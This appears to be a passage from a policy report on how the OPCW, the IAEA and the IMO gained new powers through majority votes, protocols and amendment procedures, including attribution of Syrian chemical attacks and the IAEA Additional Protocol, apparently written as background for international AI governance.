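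Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, built a fuller legal case. He concedes that Article VIII(1), which sets out the organization's tasks, is broad and that the activities it lists are only examples. But he objects that none of the powers the Convention grants is of the same kind as attribution. Verification and inspection concern whether a state possesses chemical weapons and has declared them truthfully, whereas attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict. He also argues that an investigator who blames a state assumes it had undeclared weapons, which the verification system ought to establish first.

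This premise is weak because the Convention does deal with use. Article I bans it, and part of the Verification Annex sets out how inspectors investigate alleged attacks. In paragraph 7, the Conference also openly inferred from Syria's use of sarin that the country had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons. Orakhelashvili treats that inference as a way to bypass verification, but evidence that a state has used a weapon is also evidence that it had one.

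Article VIII(5) requires the OPCW to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible", and Orakhelashvili concludes that attribution cannot be one of its activities. But the same sentence adds that the method must be consistent with achieving the objectives in good time. The clause therefore governs how inspectors carry out a task, and has little bearing on which tasks they may have. Orakhelashvili also complains later that the new team would be ineffective because it could not enter a country without consent. That fits awkwardly with his argument, since a team that needs consent is not very intrusive.

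Orakhelashvili also relies on the rule from the WHO opinion that following the correct voting procedure does not make an act valid if it exceeds the organization's powers. The rule supports his argument only if he can show on other grounds that the task lay beyond the OPCW's powers. That is harder to show than it was for a health agency, because the OPCW exists only to deal with chemical weapons.

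Orakhelashvili's best argument concerns which organ was given the task. He allows that the Conference could arguably set up an investigating body of its own, but doubts that it can give the secretariat a task the Convention does not foresee. He argues that the secretariat has a modest, supporting role, and that under Article VIII(40) it is expected to refer doubts about compliance upwards. Yet Article VIII(37) also requires the secretariat to carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". Oddly, the decision cites Article VIII(37) only for verification and leaves out this clause, which is probably the most useful one for the decision's supporters. Orakhelashvili quotes the clause but does not explain why it fails to cover the case. He might reply that the Conference cannot delegate a power it lacks, but the question would then be what the Conference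 itself may do.

He also calls the mandate a "blank cheque" to the secretariat, unlike UN peacekeeping, where the General Assembly approved funding for each operation separately. However, the Conference did vote on the funding five months after the decision.

The last objection is that the OPCW was encroaching on the Security Council's powers. Russia argued that only the Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is an important element of that power. Orakhelashvili, by contrast, accepts that a body which establishes responsibility is not an enforcement body and falls outside the Council's monopoly, though he thinks it can achieve little without the Council's binding powers. The Court had made a similar distinction in its 1962 opinion on peacekeeping.

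### Applying the 2026 opinion

In the right-to-strike case, the International Court of Justice held that "conflicting positions" among the parties rule out agreement through practice. The parties plainly held conflicting positions on the OPCW decision, since 24 states, including Russia, China and India, voted against it, and many of the same states voted against its budget a few months later. The decision is also not a later agreement on the treaty's meaning, because the parties did not agree in substance. The majority's view could still serve as supplementary evidence, though weaker than in the strike case, because the 82 states that voted in favour are only 42 per cent of the OPCW's members.

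The decision therefore has to be justified by the Convention's text and purpose, which seem to support it fairly well. Article VIII(20) requires the Conference to review compliance, and Article XII lets it restrict the rights of a member that breaks the rules. Neither power is much use against a chemical attack if nobody is allowed to establish who was responsible. This argument would probably satisfy even Judge Hackworth, who held in his 1949 dissent that implied powers must derive from express ones.

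Orakhelashvili counters that the OPCW had gone decades without treating attribution as essential, even after massive attacks such as those in Iraq in the early 1990s. The OPCW began work only in 1997, after those attacks, so the example is weak evidence. I give more weight to his broader observation that the Convention's drafters chose consultation and inspection and left out any mechanism for assigning blame. It leaves some doubt about whether a court would uphold every part of the decision, particularly the secretariat's role.

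The Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorizes the request, but it has not asked for one. Article VIII(19) would in any case limit how far a majority could take this method, because it covers only questions related to the Convention. Those might include questions about AI that helps people make chemical weapons, but not about AI in general.

### Paying for it

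Opponents next tried to block funding for attribution. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a draft 2019 budget that included it. McLeish reports 27 votes in favour, five against and eight abstentions. Council decisions need two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so the budget failed by one vote. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting no, which gives a minority more power in the Council than in the Conference.

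The Conference took up the budget in November. China and Russia proposed a working group to review how the secretariat should implement the June decision. The proposal, which would have reopened the decision without formally repealing it, failed by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. Iran and Russia then proposed three amendments to the budget, which also failed, and the Conference adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27. Russia said the budget increase for attribution was €4 million, and the secretariat sought about €1.3 million more in voluntary contributions.

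The margin had widened since June, but the dispute hurt the organization in other ways. A review conference held immediately afterward ended without an agreed report. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, traced the failure to disagreement over Syria's use of chemical weapons, the joint team and attribution. Malaysia's ambassador called the June decision a "rushed job". Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, judged the new team a step in the right direction, but one that had done political damage.

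### The Investigation and Identification Team

The secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019 and reports to the Director-General. The Conference had not defined "perpetrators", and Anthony reports that the team defined them as everyone "directly or indirectly involved" in an attack, including those who gave the orders as well as those who dropped the munition. The staff were therefore interpreting a mandate that already rested on the Conference's interpretation of the treaty.

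The team also limited its own role. It asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular person, unit or government was involved, and leaves the legal consequences to the OPCW's governing organs and to courts. It cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. It has published five reports.

| Published | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
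|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force |

The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, counts six attacks that the team has attributed to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president until December 2024. The report on Marea is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to accuse his government.

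Assad's government refused the team entry, so the team learned to work from a distance. For its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), it reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It re-examined a chlorine cylinder from the attack, which the Fact-Finding Mission had received in 2017, and had experts simulate over 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder could have reached its final position. It also tested the claim that the scene was staged. The team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which released chlorine and injured 35 people whom the team could name. But the work was slow, and the report appeared more than nine years after the attack.

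### From sanctions to readmission

The team's first report led the OPCW's other organs to act. In July 2020 the Executive Council found, by 29 votes to three with nine abstentions, that Syria had used chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. The Council gave Syria 90 days to put matters right. If Syria failed, the Council would recommend that the Conference act, the news site HSToday reported. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organization. No member had received such a sanction before. The Trench compared the vote with that of June 2018 and found that the states voting against the sanction did not outnumber those in favour in any of the OPCW's five regional groups.

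In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, on which it had sat since the organization began. Its invasion of Ukraine probably lost it more votes than the dispute over attribution did. Russia's legal position has not changed. In October 2025 its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that any effort to identify who was responsible for breaches "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). A week later he made the same complaint about a new OPCW body for such investigations, in TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*.

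Syria reversed its position after Assad fled in December 2024. In February 2025 a member of the investigation team entered the country for the first time, with the Director-General, and the new president promised full access. That September Syrian officials gave the team documents about the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. Security and logistical problems still kept the investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita.

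In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, which they had found with the authorities' help (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The finds support the Conference's 2018 inference that Syria's declaration was incomplete. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the Council acted by consensus (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). The Council also approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile at a site north of Damascus (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In November the current Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's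 cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

The majority's votes produced investigations, public findings and a sanction while Assad was in power, but they never got the team into Syria. The team entered only when a new government invited it.

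## What the nuclear agency's Board could do alone and what needed a protocol

A majority vote at the OPCW could give investigators a task but could not get them into Syria. Access was the main question for the IAEA in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had been working towards a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those they had been inspecting. The Agency's members then had to decide which remedies the Board of Governors could adopt alone and which needed each state's written consent. Their answer is an unusually clear precedent because the secretariat recorded the legal basis for each proposed measure.

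### The standard safeguards agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it leaves the contents open. In 1970 the IAEA's Board set up a committee that any member of the agency could join, and in April 1971 the Board approved a model text by consensus. The IAEA published the model as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The model is not binding, but the Board asked the Director General to use it "as the basis for negotiating safeguards agreements", and each state then concluded its own two-party treaty with the Agency.

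In the opening paragraph of the safeguards agreement, a state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under its control, which in practice means its uranium, thorium and plutonium. The next paragraph gives the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. An inspector might therefore check whether the state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything listed is accounted for, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing.

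The detailed procedures in the second half of the model are much narrower. Routine inspectors may visit only declared facilities, and inside them only the "strategic points" where the Agency and the state agree that inspectors can follow the material. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so the Agency learned little about mines and ore. States did not have to report research or manufacturing that used no nuclear material, or exports of specialised equipment. They normally had to send the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

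*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history based on the Board's own records, traces these gaps to compromises over cost and intrusion. It also attributes them to later practice, in which inspectors concentrated on whether declarations were correct and paid little attention to whether they were complete. The system did achieve its designers' main aim, as no state made a significant diversion of declared material under it.

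The model also provided for special inspections. If the Agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may consult the state and, with its agreement, gain access to further locations. If the state resists, the Board may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and require it without delay. The Board can report a refusal to the UN Security Council. Officials came to see special inspections as confrontational and worth attempting only with a compelling case.

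### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. After the war a Security Council resolution gave IAEA inspectors far wider powers, and they searched the rest of the site. In buildings the Agency had never visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and run electromagnetic machines to enrich it. At other secret sites Iraq had built or was building a conversion plant, several enrichment plants and a plant for developing the weapon.

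Much of Iraq's secret nuclear work broke its safeguards agreement, but the agreement did not cover some of it. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to the secret conversion plant. The Agency received no information about this material because it fell short of the purity threshold. Iraq was also still building several large plants, which it had no firm duty to report until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Foreign companies had sold Iraq centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, and their governments were not obliged to tell the Agency.

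Foreign intelligence services did not make up for this. At least one government suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war, and several were tracking Iraq's purchases, but none gave the Agency evidence about a particular site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough, because the Agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

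### The Board's decisions of 1992

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked members to give the inspectorate "sharper teeth". His secretariat believed the existing agreements already allowed two measures, which it proposed to the Board in November 1991.

On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to carry out special inspections and to have access to additional information and locations. The secretariat's paper had specified that these locations included undeclared ones. The Board added that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". By "reaffirming" the right, the Board claimed that the agreements already contained it. The claim was strong by the International Court of Justice's standards, because the model text mentions access to further locations and the Agency can hardly ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material if it may inspect only the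 places a state declares. Few governors objected. Pakistan, which had an older type of agreement covering only particular facilities, reminded the Board that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any change would need each state's consent.

Governors disagreed more about evidence. The secretariat wanted to use information that member states had gathered by "national means", meaning intelligence, but the Board's decision left this out. Germany and Belgium complained immediately. The German governor argued that the Director General had the authority, and even the responsibility, to use all available information, whatever its source.

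Under the other proposal, states would report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia endorsed this, although the burden would fall on others. Germany, Canada, Egypt and Cuba doubted that anyone could say so early which information was relevant, and India thought that early design data would be trivial and expensive to collect. Brazil and Argentina suggested reporting in stages, and this approach went into the final text. A state gives preliminary information when it decides to build and adds to it as the design develops. It must send a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another before nuclear material arrives.

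Diplomats call this rule modified Code 3.1, after the clause it replaced in the Subsidiary Arrangements. These technical documents set out how each safeguards agreement works in practice. The model agreement requires design information "as early as possible" and leaves the exact deadline to them. The Board could therefore change the standard clause without amending any safeguards agreement, but it could not rewrite arrangements that states had already accepted. It called on states to provide the information and asked states and the secretariat to adapt the arrangements "where appropriate".

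In February 1993 the Board endorsed a scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment. The secretariat had first proposed that states also report production, and that inspectors visit sites to check that imported equipment had arrived where the state said it had. Governments objected to the cost, and Japan argued that the equipment proposals went beyond INFCIRC/153. The final scheme was voluntary and gave inspectors no new access. China, Mexico and Algeria objected to the phrase "universal reporting system" because states did not have to take part.

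### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation on damaged fuel rods. When inspectors analysed plutonium samples and swabs from the reprocessing plant's equipment, they found signs of several operations. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Samples of the waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

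North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. In 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected the request, the Board for the first time used its power to demand one without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which also failed to make it comply. Talks with the United States eventually led to a freeze of the known plants under IAEA supervision.

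The Board's reading of its powers survived this test. Governors were reportedly "stunned to silence" by the satellite images, but the Board accepted them as evidence, which largely settled the question about intelligence that the 1992 decision had avoided. But the inspectors never got into the two sites. The Agency had carried out only one special inspection before, in Romania, where a new government invited it to examine what its predecessor had done. It did not request another in the thirty years after North Korea's refusal. In these two cases, the Agency's existing right of entry got inspectors in only where the state wanted them, and North Korea's refusal led to a finding of breach.

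The Board has had a similar experience more recently with Iran, which has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. In June 2026 the Board again used the words "essential and urgent", in a resolution passed by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*). In September it voted to report Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). On 19 November Iran had still not let the inspectors back (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

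### Iran and the design rule

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in an exchange of letters in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the Agency that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version because its parliament had never ratified the change.

The Agency replied that Iran could not suspend the new clause alone. Article 39 of the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* allows the two sides to change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement, without amending the safeguards agreement, and nothing in the text provides for suspension. The Agency's argument was stronger, because Article 39 does not make a change depend on ratification and Iran had applied the new clause for four years.

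The consequences of Iran's step were less clear. In 2009 the Agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its Subsidiary Arrangements but difficult to call a breach of its safeguards agreement. For about two decades the Agency had treated the old 180-day deadline as satisfying that agreement. Because the Board's 1992 decision raised the standard without changing the underlying treaty, a state that went back to the old standard could argue that it still met its treaty obligation.

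The dispute had practical effects in September 2009, when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Under the modified clause, Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Iran answered that under the old clause it had reported the plant early.

### How Programme 93+2 sorted the measures

The 1992 decisions left open most of the gaps that Iraq had used. In 1993 a group of outside safeguards experts advised Blix to add environmental sampling, wider reporting and a procedure for visiting suspicious sites, borrowed from the new Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany worried that the Agency would look like an "international police force" and said most of the measures would probably need further agreements with individual states. At the end of that year the secretariat set up Programme 93+2, named for the two years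 it had from 1993 to work out the technical, financial and legal consequences.

The Board took up the legal problem in March 1995. One option was for the Board or the General Conference to declare a broader interpretation of INFCIRC/153. Egypt wanted a narrow reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements required each state's explicit and voluntary commitment.

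The secretariat advised against a broad reading of the safeguards agreements, although it stood to gain most from one. It told governors that the Board could interpret the Statute and the model text liberally, but that the Agency could not be the only interpreter of the agreements themselves, because they were bilateral. It also advised against relying on voluntary permission, which a state can withdraw. For new powers, the Agency needed a further legal instrument with each state.

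UN organs may make the initial decision about the extent of their own powers, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1962 opinion on peacekeeping expenses, but they do so under a Charter that all members share. In a safeguards agreement, the state is an equal party, and a vote by the Agency's Board does not count as the state's consent.

The Board did settle one major principle at the same meeting, declaring that safeguards should verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations" and so give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. It treated this as the purpose of the agreements already in force. A dispute later arose over how far the secretariat may go in pursuing that purpose by evaluating a state's nuclear programme as a whole.

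In May 1995 the secretariat divided its proposals into Part 1, for which it already had authority, and Part 2, for which it did not. The Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. A more detailed legal evaluation, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint in full, followed in 1996. The table gives some of the evaluation's entries.

| Subject | Already allowed | Needed new authority |
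|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples, such as swabs that pick up traces of nuclear material | Wherever inspectors already had access, including special inspections | At places opened by the new access rights |
| Research | Descriptions of research that used nuclear material at known locations | Descriptions of research without nuclear material |
| New plants and suppliers | Design information from the decision to build | Information on mines and on makers of specialised equipment |
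| Surprise visits | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | No-notice access to the rest of the site |
| Inspectors' travel | Multiple-entry visas, where unannounced inspections required them | Simpler approval of individual inspectors |
| Monitoring equipment | Unattended devices and remote transmission of data | None |

Environmental sampling shows that the model agreement could accommodate a new technique far more easily than access to new places. The Agency first used sampling in Iraq, two decades after the Board approved the model. But the model lets inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", and the secretariat relied on that clause. Inspectors could therefore take swabs in a room they were already entitled to enter, but they needed new authority to take them elsewhere in the country.

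The division between the two groups of measures was not always clear. The secretariat found some basis in the existing agreements for access beyond the strategic points at a declared site, but also proposed new authority for it. It said it could already require early design information, a position Iran later challenged.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The Board gave the Part 2 measures to a committee, which worked from July 1996 to April 1997. In May 1997 the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol. An Additional Protocol is a legal document that the IAEA negotiates with an individual state. It gives inspectors more authority than the state's safeguards agreement does (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021).

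A state with a protocol reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. The reports also cover research that uses no nuclear material, companies that make specialised items such as centrifuge components, exports of such equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.

Inspectors may go anywhere on the site of a nuclear facility, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. This rule would have given them access to the buildings at Tuwaitha. At research and manufacturing locations away from nuclear sites, they may ask for access to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They may also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country.

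These rights have limits. The Agency may not check a state's reports "mechanistically or systematically", and a state may arrange a visit so as to protect commercial or military secrets. If a state cannot provide access to a research site, a factory or another place outside its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means. That concession matters most for private property. Brazil had warned the Board that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which would be subject to inspection under the early proposals.

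Before the Board received the formal draft, negotiators also dropped a US proposal that states report on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. They dropped routine reporting of imports and systematic checks on traded equipment as well.

States without nuclear weapons also complained that the new burdens would fall on them alone. In the Board's June 1996 debate, 28 of the 32 states that spoke raised this point. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model protocol could not have passed if the five recognised nuclear powers had refused to accept any of it. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

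### Why it binds only some states

The Model Additional Protocol has the same legal status as INFCIRC/153. The Board's approval settled what the Agency would ask for, but a state takes on the duties only when it concludes its own protocol and brings it into force. The IAEA's General Conference repeated in 2023 that doing so is "the sovereign decision of any State", according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project in Japan.

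Supporters have tried to make the protocol a general expectation. The EU describes a safeguards agreement together with a protocol as "the current verification standard" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil objects to treating a voluntary measure as the standard, and Russia supports universal adoption but opposes making it mandatory. The supporters' best argument is that the Treaty requires safeguards on all nuclear material, and that without the protocol the Agency cannot be confident its safeguards cover all of it. Opponents reply that the Treaty leaves the terms to an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" with the Agency, and that they have already concluded one.

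A smaller reform ran into the same limit. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection procedures. In 2005 the Board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. But it could not change existing protocols itself, so each state had to agree to amend or cancel its own. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about them.

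On 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. The 144 include the five nuclear powers and India, whose protocols are narrower or rest on voluntary offers. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146.

The states without a protocol matter more than their number suggests. In 2009 only six of the Treaty's parties without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought one into force. Algeria signed in 2018, but its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* records. Iran signed in 2003 and never ratified. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, had no protocol at the end of 2024 either.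 Nor do Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons. More than a quarter of a century after the Board approved the model, inspectors lacked these rights in several of the countries that worry governments most.

### Tasks agreed elsewhere

The Board can also accept work that states have designed outside the Agency. The IAEA Statute allows the Agency to apply safeguards to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement if the parties ask it to. States also gave the Agency work through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) lists further tasks under regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones.

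The 2015 Iran deal is the most ambitious example. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The parties wanted the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments, and the Security Council asked it to. In August 2015 the Board authorised the Director General to do so for as long as the commitments lasted, provided that funds were available and the work was consistent with the Agency's standard practices.

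The Board authorised the Agency's work, but Iran granted the extra access. Iran let inspectors monitor uranium mills and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which its safeguards agreement did not cover. It also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and agreed to seek ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The inspections began in earnest in January 2016. Two years later the United States left the deal, which weakened it badly (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News. The Board's authorisation was still in force, but the extra access was gone. In 1995 the secretariat had warned of this risk in depending on voluntary permission.

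The secretariat also looks to the Board for a mandate when the Security Council gives it instructions. In the view of the United States and its allies, earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into effect in autumn 2025. The United States told the Board in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) that the Director General needed a "clear and comprehensive mandate" for verification and reporting. The Board adopted a resolution the same day, 20 November, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) cites the Board's request as the reason it covers the Council's provisions.

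In June 2026, the United States and Iran were close to an agreement to end their war. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that if the two countries asked the Agency to verify it, "I have to go to my board" for permission (The Korea Times, *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*). Later that month, after both presidents had signed a memorandum, he said that it explicitly provided for IAEA supervision and that inspections would follow. The day before he said this, Iran's foreign ministry had denied that any visits to the bombed sites were scheduled, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026).

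Grossi needed both the Board's permission to take on the work and Iran's consent to send in inspectors. The Agency's members have divided these powers in much the same way since the 1990s. The Board has revived neglected rights, adopted new techniques and accepted new assignments by its own decision, but inspectors have gained new rights of access only from states that agreed to them. The Statute also limits which assignments the Board can accept, because it ties safeguards to nuclear materials, equipment and facilities, which leaves out general-purpose AI.

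## Changing the text: annexes, tacit acceptance and ratified amendments

The IAEA's Board cannot take on general-purpose AI under the present Statute, but the Agency's members could amend it. Most treaties that set up an organization include an amendment procedure, and many include two, a slow one for the main articles and a faster one for the annexes, which hold the technical rules. Under some of the fast procedures, a rule can bind a government that never signed it and even voted against it.

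The table starts with the procedure that needs the least consent from each state and ends with the one that needs the most.

| Procedure | Vote to adopt | What must follow | Time in a real case | Way out for an objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, list of chemicals | Executive Council recommends; if any member objects, the Conference decides, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Nothing | 20 months (2018–2020) | None, short of leaving the treaty |
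| Aviation annexes (ICAO) | Two-thirds of a 36-state Council | Nothing, unless a majority of all members disapproves | 11 months (1974–1975) | Notify a "difference" |
| Health regulations (WHO) | Majority of the World Health Assembly | Nothing | 15 months (2024–2025) | Reject or enter a reservation by a deadline |
| Shipping annexes (IMO) | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Nothing, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object | Usually 18 to 24 months | Declare non-acceptance |
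| IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of the General Conference voting | Two-thirds of all members ratify | Adopted in 1999, still pending in July 2025 | Leave the Agency |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, main articles | Majority of all members, with nobody voting against | Every state that voted in favour ratifies | Never completed | Vote no, which defeats the amendment |
| New protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus | Each state decides whether to join | Last protocol adopted in 2003, in force in 2006 | Block it, or stay out |

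### Adding to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 is the strictest and covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. A state may make them only in small amounts, for purposes such as medical research or protection against attack. It must declare the facilities to the OPCW, which inspects them.

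Under Article XV of the Convention, any member may propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

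Members first added chemicals this way after the Salisbury attack. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents. The Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but one state objected before the deadline (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The objector was Russia, which changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal to list more chemicals (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals, the Russian one in a separate decision (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Together they added five families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

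The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, just under twenty months after the first proposal. Without Russia's objection, the Novichok listing could have taken effect in about a year.

The new list gave inspectors new places to visit. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave 2 October 2020 as the latest date for declaring a facility already working with the new chemicals, with an initial inspection to follow as soon as possible. The Convention does not state when such facilities must be declared, so the secretariat worked out the deadline from neighbouring provisions. No parliament had to ratify these requirements, although governments had to check whether their own laws covered the new chemicals.

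This looks like an exception to the pattern at the IAEA, where inspectors gained new rights of access only from states that agreed to them. OPCW members had given their consent early and in general terms, when they agreed in 1993 both to inspections of any Schedule 1 facility and to a procedure that could lengthen the list.

Members could use the procedure to list a poison designed by an AI model, but not the model itself, because the annex covers only chemicals. The procedure also applies to other annexes, including the one on verification, but only for changes "of an administrative or technical nature". The Convention excludes the rules for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to a suspicious site in another, from the procedure.

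Changing the main articles is far harder. At least 65 of the 193 members must support holding an amendment conference, where at least 97 must vote in favour and none against. The amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so one slow parliament can delay it for everyone. Once in effect, it also binds states that abstained or did not attend.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

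The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance because ratification had failed. Its members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none was accepted by the required two-thirds of parties. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first. Amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

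The details vary between treaties. For MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, they are in *Article 16* (reproduced on the South African legal site acts.co.za). Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt a change to an annex. Parties then have ten months or more to object, and the change takes effect six months or more after that, so the process takes at least sixteen months. The amendment fails for everyone if objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half the world's tonnage. A single state can still declare that it does not accept the change, and the others then treat it as a non-party for that amendment only.

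MARPOL, however, requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. A ship whose government has opted out of a rule may therefore still have to follow it to enter the ports of states that accepted it.

Tacit acceptance has also expanded IMO's role. IMO cannot enforce its conventions, so governments inspect the ships that fly their flag and may check foreign ships in their ports. But the 1995 amendments to the convention on seafarers' training, in force from February 1997, gave IMO authority to vet how governments train, examine and certify crews. Governments send information to its safety committee, which judges whether they comply. Later amendments to several conventions made IMO audits of national maritime administrations compulsory from 2016. In both cases, states accepted international checks on themselves by not objecting. The auditors examine a government's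 paperwork and procedures but do not board ships to enforce rules.

### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

IMO's attempt to put a price on shipping emissions has tested how much a technical annex can include. Its Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The drafters put these rules in a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution.

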